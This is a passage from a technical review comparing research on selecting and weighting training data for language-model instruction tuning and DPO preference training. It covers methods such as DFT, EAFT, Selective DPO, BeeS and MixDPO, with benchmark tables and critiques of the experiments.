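Here $d$ is the dimension of the representation, $\Delta$ is the diameter of the pool, $\delta$ sets the probability that the bound fails, and $C$ and $C_d$ are constants. The first two terms shrink as the budget $B$ grows, but the first shrinks very slowly. With the paper's value of $d = 8{,}192$, raising $B$ from 500 to 10,000 lowers the first term by only about 0.04%. A simpler explanation is that a targeted method runs out of close matches and must select more distant ones. The third term does not depend on the budget, so the bound allows a lasting advantage when the pool differs greatly from the target task.

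The results also depend on the pool. With the newer Dolci Instruct pool, RDS+ and the embedding model matched or beat LESS on test scores, and no rule for picking examples was consistently best.

### What defenders of selection can reply

None of these re-tests includes the newest uncertainty scores. Li, Wang and colleagues' answer-divergence method beat random selection in all six settings they tested, but on smaller pools. It selects examples from across the pool, so it avoids the narrow subsets that seem to have hurt the older scores. A test on a pool of a million examples would show whether it still beats random selection at that scale.

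Defenders of selection can also point out that developers had already cleaned many of the test pools. In a noisy pool, a random subset has about the same proportion of bad examples as the pool. Diddee and Ippolito found some evidence that selection rules recognise useful data, because models trained on random subsets of the examples that no strategy had chosen did worse than all the others in most tests. But noise is a poor argument for selecting by difficulty, since wrong answers often have a high loss. On Ivison and colleagues' uncleaned pool, selecting the highest-loss examples did worse than random selection in all three settings.

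The evidence for selection is strongest when the developer knows the target task. With only eight sample problems, RDS+ raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, to 33.9, compared with 17.4 for random selection from the same 5.8 million examples. But a general assistant has no single target task, and the Arena Hard result on the Tülu 3 pool shows how much selecting for a poor substitute can lower performance.

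Very small budgets also favour targeted selection, but not selection by difficulty scores, which did worst on Tülu 3 at 1%. Selecting a very small subset does not necessarily save compute. Choosing 500 of 50,000 examples with the cluster selector and training on them for three epochs takes as much compute as training on about 6,000 random examples, or 12% of the pool. In Pandia and colleagues' experiment, random subsets of 10% and 15% averaged 47.1 and 49.3, compared with 46.9 for the selected 1%. Such a small subset makes more sense when something other than compute limits its size, for instance when an expert has to check or rewrite every answer.

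## Experiments that weight examples and tokens in the instruction-tuning loss

A developer can keep every example and weight each one, or each token in it. Token weights need almost no extra compute, since training already calculates every token's probability, and they can give the one hard step in an answer a different weight from the routine words around it.

### From log-probability to probability

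Improbable tokens dominate training under the ordinary loss, because it raises the logit of a correct token with probability $p$ with strength $1-p$. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Generalization of SFT* that this is why supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the broader name for training on example answers, generalises poorly. The gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, so the updates become very large when $p$ is small. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by $p$ to cancel the division. The strength becomes $p(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = 0.5$.

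| Probability of the correct token | Push under the ordinary loss, $1-p$ | Push under DFT, $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The ordinary loss pushes up the token at probability 0.01 ten times as hard as the token at 0.9, whereas DFT pushes it about a ninth as hard. Wu and colleagues derive the method from reinforcement learning, but in effect it favours tokens on which the model is undecided. The training code has to treat the multiplier, which is the token's probability $p$, as a constant, because otherwise minimising $-p\log p$ would lower the probability of every correct token that starts below $1/e$, or 0.37.

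Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions from the NuminaMath-CoT collection. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 sampled answers per problem.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary loss | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
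| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

With DFT, a one-line change to the ordinary loss, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B averaged 62.3 on programming tests in several languages, a large gain over its 57.6 with the ordinary loss. The result reversed on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine. The ordinary loss raised accuracy there from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

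The weights have to apply to individual tokens. When Wu and colleagues weighted each whole answer by its probability, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 15.8, about the same as before training. A long answer has a tiny probability, so its weight is almost zero. For example, 300 tokens at 0.8 each give about $10^{-29}$. The geometric mean of the token probabilities avoids this problem, but the model still scored only 17.2, slightly less than with equal weights.

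### When to trust the model's expectations

Multiplying by $p$ means trusting what the model learned in pretraining. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, asked when that trust pays off. They put both losses into one family,

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1-p^\alpha}{\alpha},$$

which pushes the correct token with strength $p^\alpha(1-p)$. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary loss. At $\alpha = 1$ it gives the same gradient as DFT, and at $\alpha = 10$ the push peaks at a probability of 0.91.

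The researchers estimated a model's prior knowledge of a task by averaging the probabilities it gives to the training answers before fine-tuning. The puzzles in the last row, in which the model reads words drawn with text characters, are almost absent from pretraining data.

| Task and model | Mean token probability | Ordinary loss | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | **36.5** |
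| Mathematics, LLaMA-3.1 8B | 0.76 | 6.5 | **10.6** |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1 8B | about 0.50 | **47.2** | 45.9 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5 7B | about 0.01 | **35.2** | 0.0 |

On the puzzles, training with the probability-based loss gave worse results than not training at all. On a measure of how similar its answers were to the correct ones, Qwen2.5 7B scored 44.9 before training, 10.2 after training with the probability-based loss, and 82.5 after training with the ordinary loss.

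Most of the gain in mathematics seems to come from ignoring improbable tokens rather than from the exact shape of the loss curve. When Li, Qiu and colleagues kept the ordinary loss but skipped tokens with a probability below 0.2, Qwen2.5-Math 7B scored 38.2. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, training on only the most probable 10% of tokens also beat ordinary training on all tokens.

They then trained three Qwen2.5 models on the same general instruction-tuning data, varying only model size. In head-to-head comparisons on AlpacaEval, the ordinary loss won with 3 billion parameters and the probability-based loss won with 14 billion. A developer could therefore choose the loss by first measuring the mean probability the model assigns to the training answers. This is a rough guide, because a model can be confident and wrong, and the choice of loss makes little difference at intermediate probabilities.

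The probability-based loss also reduces variety. Suppose 60% of the training answers continue a sentence with one word and 40% with another, and the model gives the first word probability $q$. The ordinary loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$. Minimising the probability-based loss instead maximises $0.6q + 0.4(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 1$. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves more generally that a model trained with DFT eventually puts all its probability on the most common token. *PriFT* (2026) found that during training the probabilities of many likely tokens quickly rose to nearly 1, while those of many unlikely tokens stayed near 0. This may do little harm in a mathematics problem with one right answer, but an assistant that answers open-ended requests could lose legitimate alternatives.

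### Tokens that contradict a confident model

A token can have low probability because the model spreads probability over many tokens, or because it concentrates probability on a different one. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, separate these cases by the entropy of the model's prediction. They call a token with low probability and low entropy a "confident conflict". Their example is an answer that contains "truncated icosahedron" where the model gives "ball" a high probability. They argue that training the model to produce such tokens overwrites what it learned earlier.

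The EAFT method multiplies each token's loss by the entropy of the model's 20 most likely next tokens, divided by $\ln 20$ so that the weight lies between 0 and 1. A correct token with probability 0.05 gets a weight of about 0.07 if the model gives the remaining 0.95 to a single other token, and a weight of 1 if the model spreads its probability evenly over 20 tokens.

| Rest of the prediction | Entropy | Ordinary push | DFT push | EAFT push |
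|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rival at 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.063 |
| Nineteen rivals at 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.95 |

DFT cannot tell the two tokens apart, while EAFT pushes the second 15 times as hard as the first.

Diao and colleagues trained three models on 19,000 correct mathematics answers written by a much larger Qwen model. One method they compared against was FLOW, introduced in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues, 2025). FLOW gives a whole example more weight if the original model has a low loss on it. Each cell below shows the average mathematics score, then the average on three general tests, over three runs.

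| Model | Before training | Ordinary loss | DFT | FLOW | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 68.3 / 81.1 | 69.4 / 76.5 | 63.5 / 78.1 | 69.2 / 79.1 | 69.3 / 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 43.8 / 84.8 | 66.5 / 81.6 | 55.3 / 80.7 | 65.4 / 82.4 | 65.5 / 83.7 |
| GLM-4 9B | 34.5 / 76.6 | 40.1 / 70.6 | 36.4 / 68.2 | 40.4 / 71.4 | 39.4 / 72.7 |

EAFT did not improve mathematics scores over the ordinary, equally weighted loss, but it reduced forgetting. The general score fell by 1.0 to 3.9 points with EAFT and by 3.2 to 6.0 with the ordinary loss. For all three models, EAFT also had higher mathematics and general scores than training with a penalty for drifting from the original model, so its benefit probably doesn't come only from changing the model less. For Qwen3 4B, however, most of the forgetting was on one test of Chinese pronouns, where ordinary training lowered the score by 10.7 points,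 compared with only 0.6 on MMLU.

The pattern was similar in two other fields. After training on medical questions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained about a point on medical tests with either loss, but its general score fell by 1.6 points with EAFT and 4.8 with the ordinary loss. In training on software tool use, EAFT raised the target test score by 0.3 points and lowered the general score by 3.6, while the ordinary loss raised the target score by 0.9 and lowered the general score by 6.3.

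DFT did worse than the ordinary loss in mathematics with all three models, by 4 to 11 points. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that DFT suits models that already know the subject. The reason may be that a stronger model wrote the training answers and Diao and colleagues kept only the correct ones, so a token the model found improbable was more likely to be an improvement than a mistake. It may also matter that these models had already learned to follow instructions, whereas most of those in Wu and colleagues' main experiment had not. No experiment here varies these factors separately.

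### Errors and new knowledge

Whether to suppress an improbable token depends on why it is improbable. The entropy helps only partly, because each of its two levels covers a case worth learning and one that is not:

| Reason for the low probability | Typical entropy | Worth learning? |
|---|---|---|
| The training answer is wrong | low | no |
| The model confidently believes something false | low | yes |
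| The answer uses one of many good phrasings | high | hardly |
| The model never learned the fact | high | yes |

Researchers disagree about which tokens to emphasize, even when they use the same two numbers. EAFT suppresses low-entropy tokens, but *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) recommends still weighting them heavily when the model gets them wrong, since a mistake where only one continuation fits can ruin an answer. That paper gives less weight to high-entropy tokens, which include fillers such as "umm". *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) concentrates on tokens whose raw score is close to that of their strongest competitor, and gives less weight to tokens that the model has already mastered or that have little support.

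Diao and colleagues acknowledge the second row of the table as a limitation of their method. If a developer wants to correct an outdated fact, EAFT treats the correction as a conflict and suppresses it. It also preserves a model's confident errors. Low-entropy tokens contain useful information even in mathematics. When Diao and colleagues dropped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, Qwen3 4B scored 65.6, down from 68.3 before training.

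A developer needs information from outside the model to tell the rows apart. Checking final answers removes many of the errors in the first row, and collecting several good answers to the same prompt would expose the arbitrary phrasings in the third. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) instead weights tokens by their role, such as whether they belong to the answer, a citation or the surrounding prose.

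### Whether the effect of weights lasts

Example weights may stop mattering after enough training. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After enough epochs, networks with very different weights behaved almost alike.

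The shape of the loss explains this. Once a network classifies an example correctly by a large margin $m$, the cross-entropy loss is close to $e^{-m}$. A weight $w$ changes it to

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)},$$

so the example counts as if its margin were smaller by $\ln w$. Even for a weight of 256, that is only 5.5. A large network can fit all its training data and keep increasing the margins, and a fixed shift of 5.5 then matters less and less. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account of the effect. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that the earlier demonstrations all used losses with this exponential tail.

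Unlike weighting examples, removing part of one class from the training data caused a lasting shift in the network's predictions in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. Weighting the remaining examples did not undo the shift. Penalising large parameters restored some of the influence of the example weights.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied the early phase of training on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. With equal weights, the network did not learn to tell the rare digits apart until around step 183. With larger weights on the rare digits, it distinguished all four by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both weightings end in the same state, so the weights change only the order and speed of learning.

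Instruction tuning usually stops long before the effect of the weights fades. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. The effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, while developers typically fine-tuned BERT for 3 or 4. Fading is more likely to matter when a developer trains for many epochs on a thousand examples. The theory also assumes fixed weights, whereas DFT and EAFT recompute theirs as the model changes. If DFT gives a token a tiny weight at the start, the token's probability may never rise enough to increase that weight.

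Wu and colleagues found that, with Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, DFT passed the best score of the ordinary loss within 10 to 20 training steps, and the ordinary loss did not catch up later in the run. This does not seem to fit the explanation that weights mainly change the speed of learning, because longer training with equal weights should then catch up.

### Weights on whole examples

There is little evidence for weighting whole examples. Two experiments from September and October 2026 test this method directly on language models with up to 8 billion parameters, and both focus on mathematics.

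FLOW gives each example the weight $e^{-\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss under the original model and $\tau$ is the median loss. An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with three times that loss gets 0.05. Sanyal and colleagues reported that a small Gemma model trained with FLOW scored 0.8% lower on GSM8K than with ordinary fine-tuning but kept 5.4% more of its earlier accuracy.

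*DRIVE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight early in training to examples that the original model finds easy, and later to examples on which the current model still has a high loss. It also gives more weight to examples unlike the rest. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on a large set of mathematics problems. The general score averages tests of common sense, knowledge and programming.

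| Training method | General score | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 49.5 | 76.9 |
| Equal weights, small adapter only | 56.9 | 74.5 |
| FLOW | 57.0 | 73.9 |
| DRIVE, favouring easy examples throughout | **58.4** | 73.2 |
| DRIVE, favouring hard examples throughout | 52.2 | **79.8** |
| DRIVE, easy first and hard later | 57.5 | 77.0 |

Favouring hard examples improved the new skill most, while favouring easy ones best protected the old skills. The full method did well on both, and its advantage in the average of the two scores persisted across five runs with each of three models. With the two smaller models, though, it scored slightly lower on GSM8K than equal weights did. FLOW did about as well as training a small adapter with equal weights, so a developer who only wants to limit forgetting may not need example weights.

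In *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) measure difficulty by whether the model can answer the question correctly. Before each update, the model attempts the question twice, and the reference answer gets a weight of 1 minus the share of correct attempts. They trained Qwen3 models for one epoch on 10,000 multiple-choice mathematics questions.

| Model | MATH-500, equal weights | MATH-500, success-rate weights | GPQA, equal weights | GPQA, success-rate weights |
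|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 24.2 | 24.2 | 15.7 | 20.2 |
| 1.7B | 52.2 | 57.4 | 17.2 | 26.3 |
| 4B | 76.4 | 79.0 | 27.3 | 32.3 |

The gains on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, look larger than they are. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Several scores are below that, which suggests that the models often failed to give an answer in the required form. The 1.7-billion-parameter model had scored 56.4 on MATH-500 before training, so the loss weights mostly prevented damage from the fine-tuning.

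Wen and colleagues tested whether their method merely lowers the learning rate by assigning random weights with the same average as the real ones, a control that other weighting studies could copy. With the smallest model, random weights scored 21.4 on MATH-500 and success-rate weights scored 24.0, so it did matter which examples got more weight. But equal weights scored 24.2. Estimating the success rates also takes compute, because the model attempts each question twice. If the attempts are about as long as the reference answer, they add the equivalent of at least 2 forward passes to the 3 for training. With that total compute, ordinary fine-tuning could run for about 1.7 epochs instead of one.

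## Experiments on labelled preference pairs: keep the hard ones or the easy ones

Two papers from 2025 rank labelled preference pairs by essentially the same score but recommend nearly opposite subsets. One drops the pairs that are hardest for a DPO-trained model, and the other trains only on those pairs. Most of the other evidence supports dropping pairs whose labels strongly conflict with the scoring model's output. The evidence is less clear on near-ties and the very easiest pairs. In nearly all these experiments the labels already exist, so selection can reduce training compute or improve the model, but it cannot reduce the amount of labelling.

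### Dropping the pairs with high loss

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some pairs are too difficult for a given model and that training on them makes it worse. To test whether difficulty is a stable property of a pair, they first ran DPO 40 times, using four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and different subsets of the data. For each of 300 held-out pairs, they recorded the step after which the implicit reward gap stayed above 0.4. The models learned the pairs in much the same order in every run.

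Checking every pair after every update would take too much compute for a whole dataset, so Selective DPO uses held-out loss instead. It splits the dataset in half at random, trains a scoring model on each half, and computes each model's DPO loss on the half it has not seen. It repeats this with two more random splits, giving six scoring models and three loss values per pair. The paper calls the scoring models reference models, but they are not the fixed reference model in DPO's loss. The final model trains on the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss, from easy to hard. A pair's average loss correlated at about 0.93 with the average step at which models learned it.

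Across four models trained on UltraFeedback, including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%. A shuffled set of easy pairs did about as well as a sorted one, so the order of the pairs mattered little. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral 7B's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' preference for long answers, was 15.1% with ordinary DPO and 27.1% with Selective DPO. For Llama 3 8B, the rates were 18.2% and 24.9%. The DPO figures come from an earlier paper, and the comparison includes no model trained on a random half of the pairs.

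The method also takes more compute than it saves. Training six scoring models on half the data each takes as much compute as three epochs on the full dataset, and training the final model adds another half epoch. The total is at least 3.5 times the compute of one ordinary epoch, not counting the scoring itself.

Gao and colleagues attribute the harm from hard pairs to limited model capacity. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on increasing shares of a 7,000-pair dataset, adding the easiest pairs first, and fitted a curve to the win rates from ten runs per size. The best share of the data was 64% for 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. This trend fits their explanation, though larger models may also tolerate wrong labels better.

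To test whether wrong labels were the cause, they flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in the same dataset and trained Mistral 7B again. Performance still fell, so it is unlikely that most of those labels were wrong, but many could be. If 30% were wrong, flipping every label would make 70% wrong, and if half were wrong, half would still be wrong after flipping. The paper's appendix describes the hardest pairs as "likely mislabeled". In one, the prompt is a request for punctuation, and a long travel description is labelled as better than the plain, correct answer.

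A more selective correction on UltraFeedback is better evidence for their view. Flipping only the labels that contradicted a separate reward model's scores raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama 3, far less than dropping the hard pairs did.

Dropping hard pairs can also lower mathematics scores. Mistral scored 30.4 on GSM8K after ordinary DPO but 14.5 after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues explain that mathematics is common among the difficult pairs, and that the model often gave correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back up to 28.6. The other three models scored 0.8 to 6.1 points lower on GSM8K with Selective DPO than with ordinary DPO.

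### Keeping the pairs with small gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend training on difficult pairs. They compute the implicit reward gap with two existing versions of Llama 3 8B, one from before preference training and one from after, which takes four forward passes per pair. They keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps and use them to train a different model, the instruction-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for four preference datasets.

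| Dataset | Random 10% | Smallest gaps, 10% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 16.6 | 17.9 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 19.6 | 20.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 17.5 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 18.6 | 19.9 | 18.7 |

Across raw and length-controlled win rates, the small-gap subset beat the full dataset in seven of eight comparisons and random selection in all eight. The average length-controlled gain over random selection was 1.1 points. With 805 test prompts, chance typically moves a win rate of this size by about 1.4 points, and the paper reports no repeated runs, so the agreement across four datasets is more convincing than any single difference.

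Qi and colleagues also trained reward models and measured how often they ranked test pairs correctly. The small-gap subset beat random selection on all four datasets, by 1.3 to 4.0 points, but beat the full data only on SHP. Accuracy on reasoning pairs fell here too. On the Skywork data, it was 84% with all the data, 63% with random pairs and 61% with the smallest-gap pairs.

### The same ranking, read from opposite ends

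The DPO loss on a pair falls as its implicit reward gap rises, so the pairs with the highest loss are those with the smallest signed gap. If both groups used the same scoring model, the half that Gao and colleagues drop would contain every pair that Qi and colleagues keep.

| Implicit reward gap | Loss | Gradient weight | Entropy | Order by smallest gap | Order by lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
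| −4 | 4.02 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 3 | 1 |

Qi and colleagues justify their rule by arguing that a small gap means the model is uncertain and that the gradient is largest there. The entropy peaks at a gap of zero, but the gradient weight keeps rising as the gap becomes more negative. They avoid this problem by assuming that well-labelled pairs have gaps of zero or more.

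Their selection rule has no such limit, because it ranks pairs by the signed gap, not its absolute value. It starts with the pairs where the scoring model most confidently contradicts the label and only then reaches the near-ties. If the scoring model contradicts at least 10% of the labels, every selected pair has a negative gap. Selecting by the absolute value would fit the argument about uncertainty much better.

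### Near-ties and contradicted labels

In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested near-ties and contradicted labels separately. They trained Llama 3.2 3B separately on the 2,000 pairs with the most positive implicit gaps, the 2,000 nearest zero and the 2,000 most negative. They did this for Reddit summaries (TL;DR), Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues (HH), and UltraFeedback. The table shows win rates with GPT-4 as judge.

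| Dataset | Random | Most positive | Near zero | Most negative | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 46.5 | 30.8 | 43.0 | 19.8 | 36.8 |
| HH | 84.3 | 92.3 | 81.3 | 32.0 | 92.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 82.9 | 89.8 | 77.1 | 37.0 | 81.0 |

Training on the pairs with the most negative gaps did far worse than training on random pairs on every dataset, while training on near-ties was only 3 to 6 points worse than random. This comparison is the closest to a direct test of the two rules, because one scoring model ranked all the pairs, and it is clear evidence against choosing the smallest signed gaps.

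Deng and colleagues found that the training loss fell as quickly on the most negative pairs as on the most positive ones, and levelled off only on the near-ties. This fits poorly with the idea that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity, since the model learned the contradicted pairs easily. Those pairs seem to do harm because they train the model in the opposite direction from most of the others.

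Subset size may partly explain why the smallest gaps worked for Qi and colleagues, even on UltraFeedback. Two thousand pairs are about 3% of UltraFeedback, and a smaller share contains more extreme contradictions. In Qi and colleagues' test on SHP, the reward model's accuracy was 62.8% with the lowest 5% of gaps, 70.6% with 10%, 71.1% with 15% and 70.1% with all the data. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the poor result at 5%, because that subset had about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the 10% subset of UltraFeedback. Wrong labels concentrated at the bottom of the ranking would explain it, although there is no random 5% subset for comparison.

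The scoring models also differ. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on halves of the same dataset, so a high loss marks a pair that departs from the dataset's usual pattern. Qi and colleagues used finished models that had learned their preferences elsewhere. When such a model contradicts a label, its preferences may simply differ from those of the dataset's raters, and the pair could still be useful for training the new model. Two other scoring models gave similar reward-model accuracy on Skywork, 74.9% and 75.0% compared with 75.9%, but they were also finished models.

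The choice of judge matters as well. Gao and colleagues used a reward model as judge in the experiments on difficulty and GPT-4 Turbo for the AlpacaEval results. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, re-tested Selective DPO with GPT-4.1 as judge:

| Model | Length-controlled: DPO | Length-controlled: Selective DPO | Raw: DPO | Raw: Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
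| Llama 3 8B | 9.4 | 8.9 | 16.8 | 30.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.1 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

Selective DPO's large raw advantage with Llama 3 disappeared after the correction for length. Gao and colleagues list a tendency towards longer responses as a limitation. But the re-test may have used poor settings. With the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO scored only 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for ordinary DPO, which looks more like the result of a failed training run than of a weak selection rule.

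Qi and colleagues also report that their method outperformed a baseline called SDPO, which they attribute to Gao and colleagues. But they describe SDPO as choosing pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty. Selective DPO works differently, so this result does not settle the conflict.

### Large gaps, up to a point

Deng and colleagues offer a theory, based on label noise, for preferring pairs with large reward gaps. Suppose the true gap is 2, so that the better response should win 88% of the time, and noise adds or subtracts 3 with equal chance. The better response then wins 99% of the time when noise adds 3 and 27% when it subtracts 3, or 63% on average. A model trained on these labels learns a gap of only 0.54. Pairs with large measured gaps bias the learned gap upward instead, because noise rarely reverses their labels and has often exaggerated their gaps. The two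 effects may not cancel.

A measured gap is only as good as the model that measures it. On UltraFeedback, DPO's implicit gaps correlated only weakly with those of a separate reward model. On TL;DR, the largest implicit gaps even did worse than random selection. Deng and colleagues' method, BeeS, therefore combines both sources. It converts each gap into a probability $p_k$ that the label is right, by a linear rule, and then computes

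$$P = \frac{\prod_k p_k}{\prod_k p_k + \prod_k (1-p_k)}.$$

Two probabilities of 0.9 combine to give 0.99, but 0.9 and 0.2 give only 0.69, the same as two probabilities of 0.6, so a low probability from one source is enough to lower a pair's rank. With 2,000 TL;DR pairs, selecting by this ranking gave a win rate of 83.3%, compared with 46.5% for random selection.

In a larger test, they selected 6,000 pairs, about 10% of the data, and trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. The second dataset, Llama-UltraFeedback, has responses written by the instruction-tuned model. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

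| Dataset and model | Random | Largest external gaps | Largest implicit gaps | BeeS | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, base | 12.3 | 16.6 | 19.3 | 19.5 | 17.3 |
| UltraFeedback, instruct | 22.7 | 26.3 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama-UltraFeedback, base | 11.6 | 21.1 | 18.9 | 21.7 | 19.9 |
| Llama-UltraFeedback, instruct | 31.5 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |

The gains of 5 to 10 points over random selection are much larger than those Qi and colleagues found for small gaps. Some of the gain may come from faster learning. Every run lasted two epochs, so the 10% subsets got a tenth of the updates that the full dataset did, and Deng and colleagues report that the implicit gap grew fastest on the BeeS pairs. Training on the random pairs for more epochs or at a higher learning rate would have shown whether they were less useful or just slower to learn.

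A larger reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses is not always better. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled 200 responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. They marked seven points in the scores: the lowest, the highest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. They built 21 datasets, one for every combination of a preferred and a rejected point, and trained four models on each.

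Xiao and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on pairs of responses with different score gaps. Pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean score with one that was one standard deviation above gave a length-controlled win rate of 34.6%. Pairing the same response with one that was two standard deviations below the mean gave 48.2%. The usual method of pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest has the largest gap and reached the lowest training loss, but its win rate was about 3 points below 48.2%, which they suspect was due to overfitting.

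These pairs differ in the quality of the rejected response as well as in the gap, so the gap may not fully explain the results. In practice, Xiao and colleagues use the lowest-scoring of five responses as the rejected one. If scores follow a normal distribution, as they assume, that response is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. Avoiding the extreme low end of the distribution may therefore matter more than choosing an exact position within it.

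Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, also found that the middle of the range works best. They measured the influence of a training pair $d$ by comparing its gradient with the average gradient on $n$ validation pairs $v_i$:

$$I(d) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(v_i)\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(d).$$

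A positive influence value means training on the pair should also reduce the loss on the validation pairs. The experiment split 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third. Training on the lowest third raised the loss on held-out pairs and pushed the average gap below zero. With the highest third, the held-out loss fell at first and then rose while the average gap kept growing, which suggests the model was enlarging some gaps at the expense of others. Only the middle third improved both measures steadily.

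Computing this influence took about 10 hours for 5,000 pairs with a 1-billion-parameter model, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two scores that together took 5 minutes. One is the implicit reward gap. The other is the difference between the pair's loss under the current model and under a model trained on the validation pairs. They keep the pairs in the middle range of both scores. With five models, this rule beat a random subset of the same size by 7 to 12 points on AlpacaEval and also beat the full dataset. The rule kept between 52% and 64% of the pairs, depending on the model, so some of the gain may come from tuning the thresholds.

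Like Selective DPO and BeeS, this rule drops the pairs with the smallest gaps, but it also drops those with the largest gaps, which BeeS keeps. The two findings are compatible because the gaps are computed differently. Zhang and colleagues use the model they are training, after an epoch on the same data, so a large gap marks a pair that the model has already learned and that has almost no gradient left. Deng and colleagues use a separate 3-billion-parameter model trained on only 2,000 pairs, so a large gap is more likely to mark a clear preference that the larger model still has to learn.

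### A different loss for near-ties

Near-ties are a particular problem for DPO because its loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. Both log-ratios can fall, say from 0 to −5 for the preferred response and −7 for the rejected one, and the loss still improves. When the two responses share most of their wording, lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other.

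Pang and colleagues therefore keep the near-ties but train on them with the ordinary instruction-tuning loss, which raises the probability of the preferred response. Their method, MixDPO, measures difficulty by the difference between the ratings that a judge model gave the two responses when the dataset was built. In UltraFeedback, 7,387 pairs have a difference below 0.5. MixDPO first trains with DPO on all the other pairs, from easy to hard, and then trains on the preferred responses from these 7,387 pairs.

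With Llama 3 8B, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% to 14.4% and the raw win rate from 16.8% to 36.7%, compared with ordinary DPO. But on the harder prompts of Arena-Hard, the win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. The threshold also matters greatly:

| Pairs moved to the instruction-tuning loss | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 9.4 | 16.8 |
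| Difference below 0.5 | 14.4 | 36.7 |
| Difference below 1.0 | 6.5 | 25.5 |
| Difference below 1.5, about half the data | 3.8 | 2.6 |

Pang and colleagues also tried stopping after the DPO stage, which amounts to discarding the near-ties. Adding the second stage improved the length-controlled win rate but did not change the raw win rate much. This shows that training on the preferred responses helps, but not that they have to come from near-ties. The experiments did not test whether the same number of preferred responses from the easy pairs would have worked as well.

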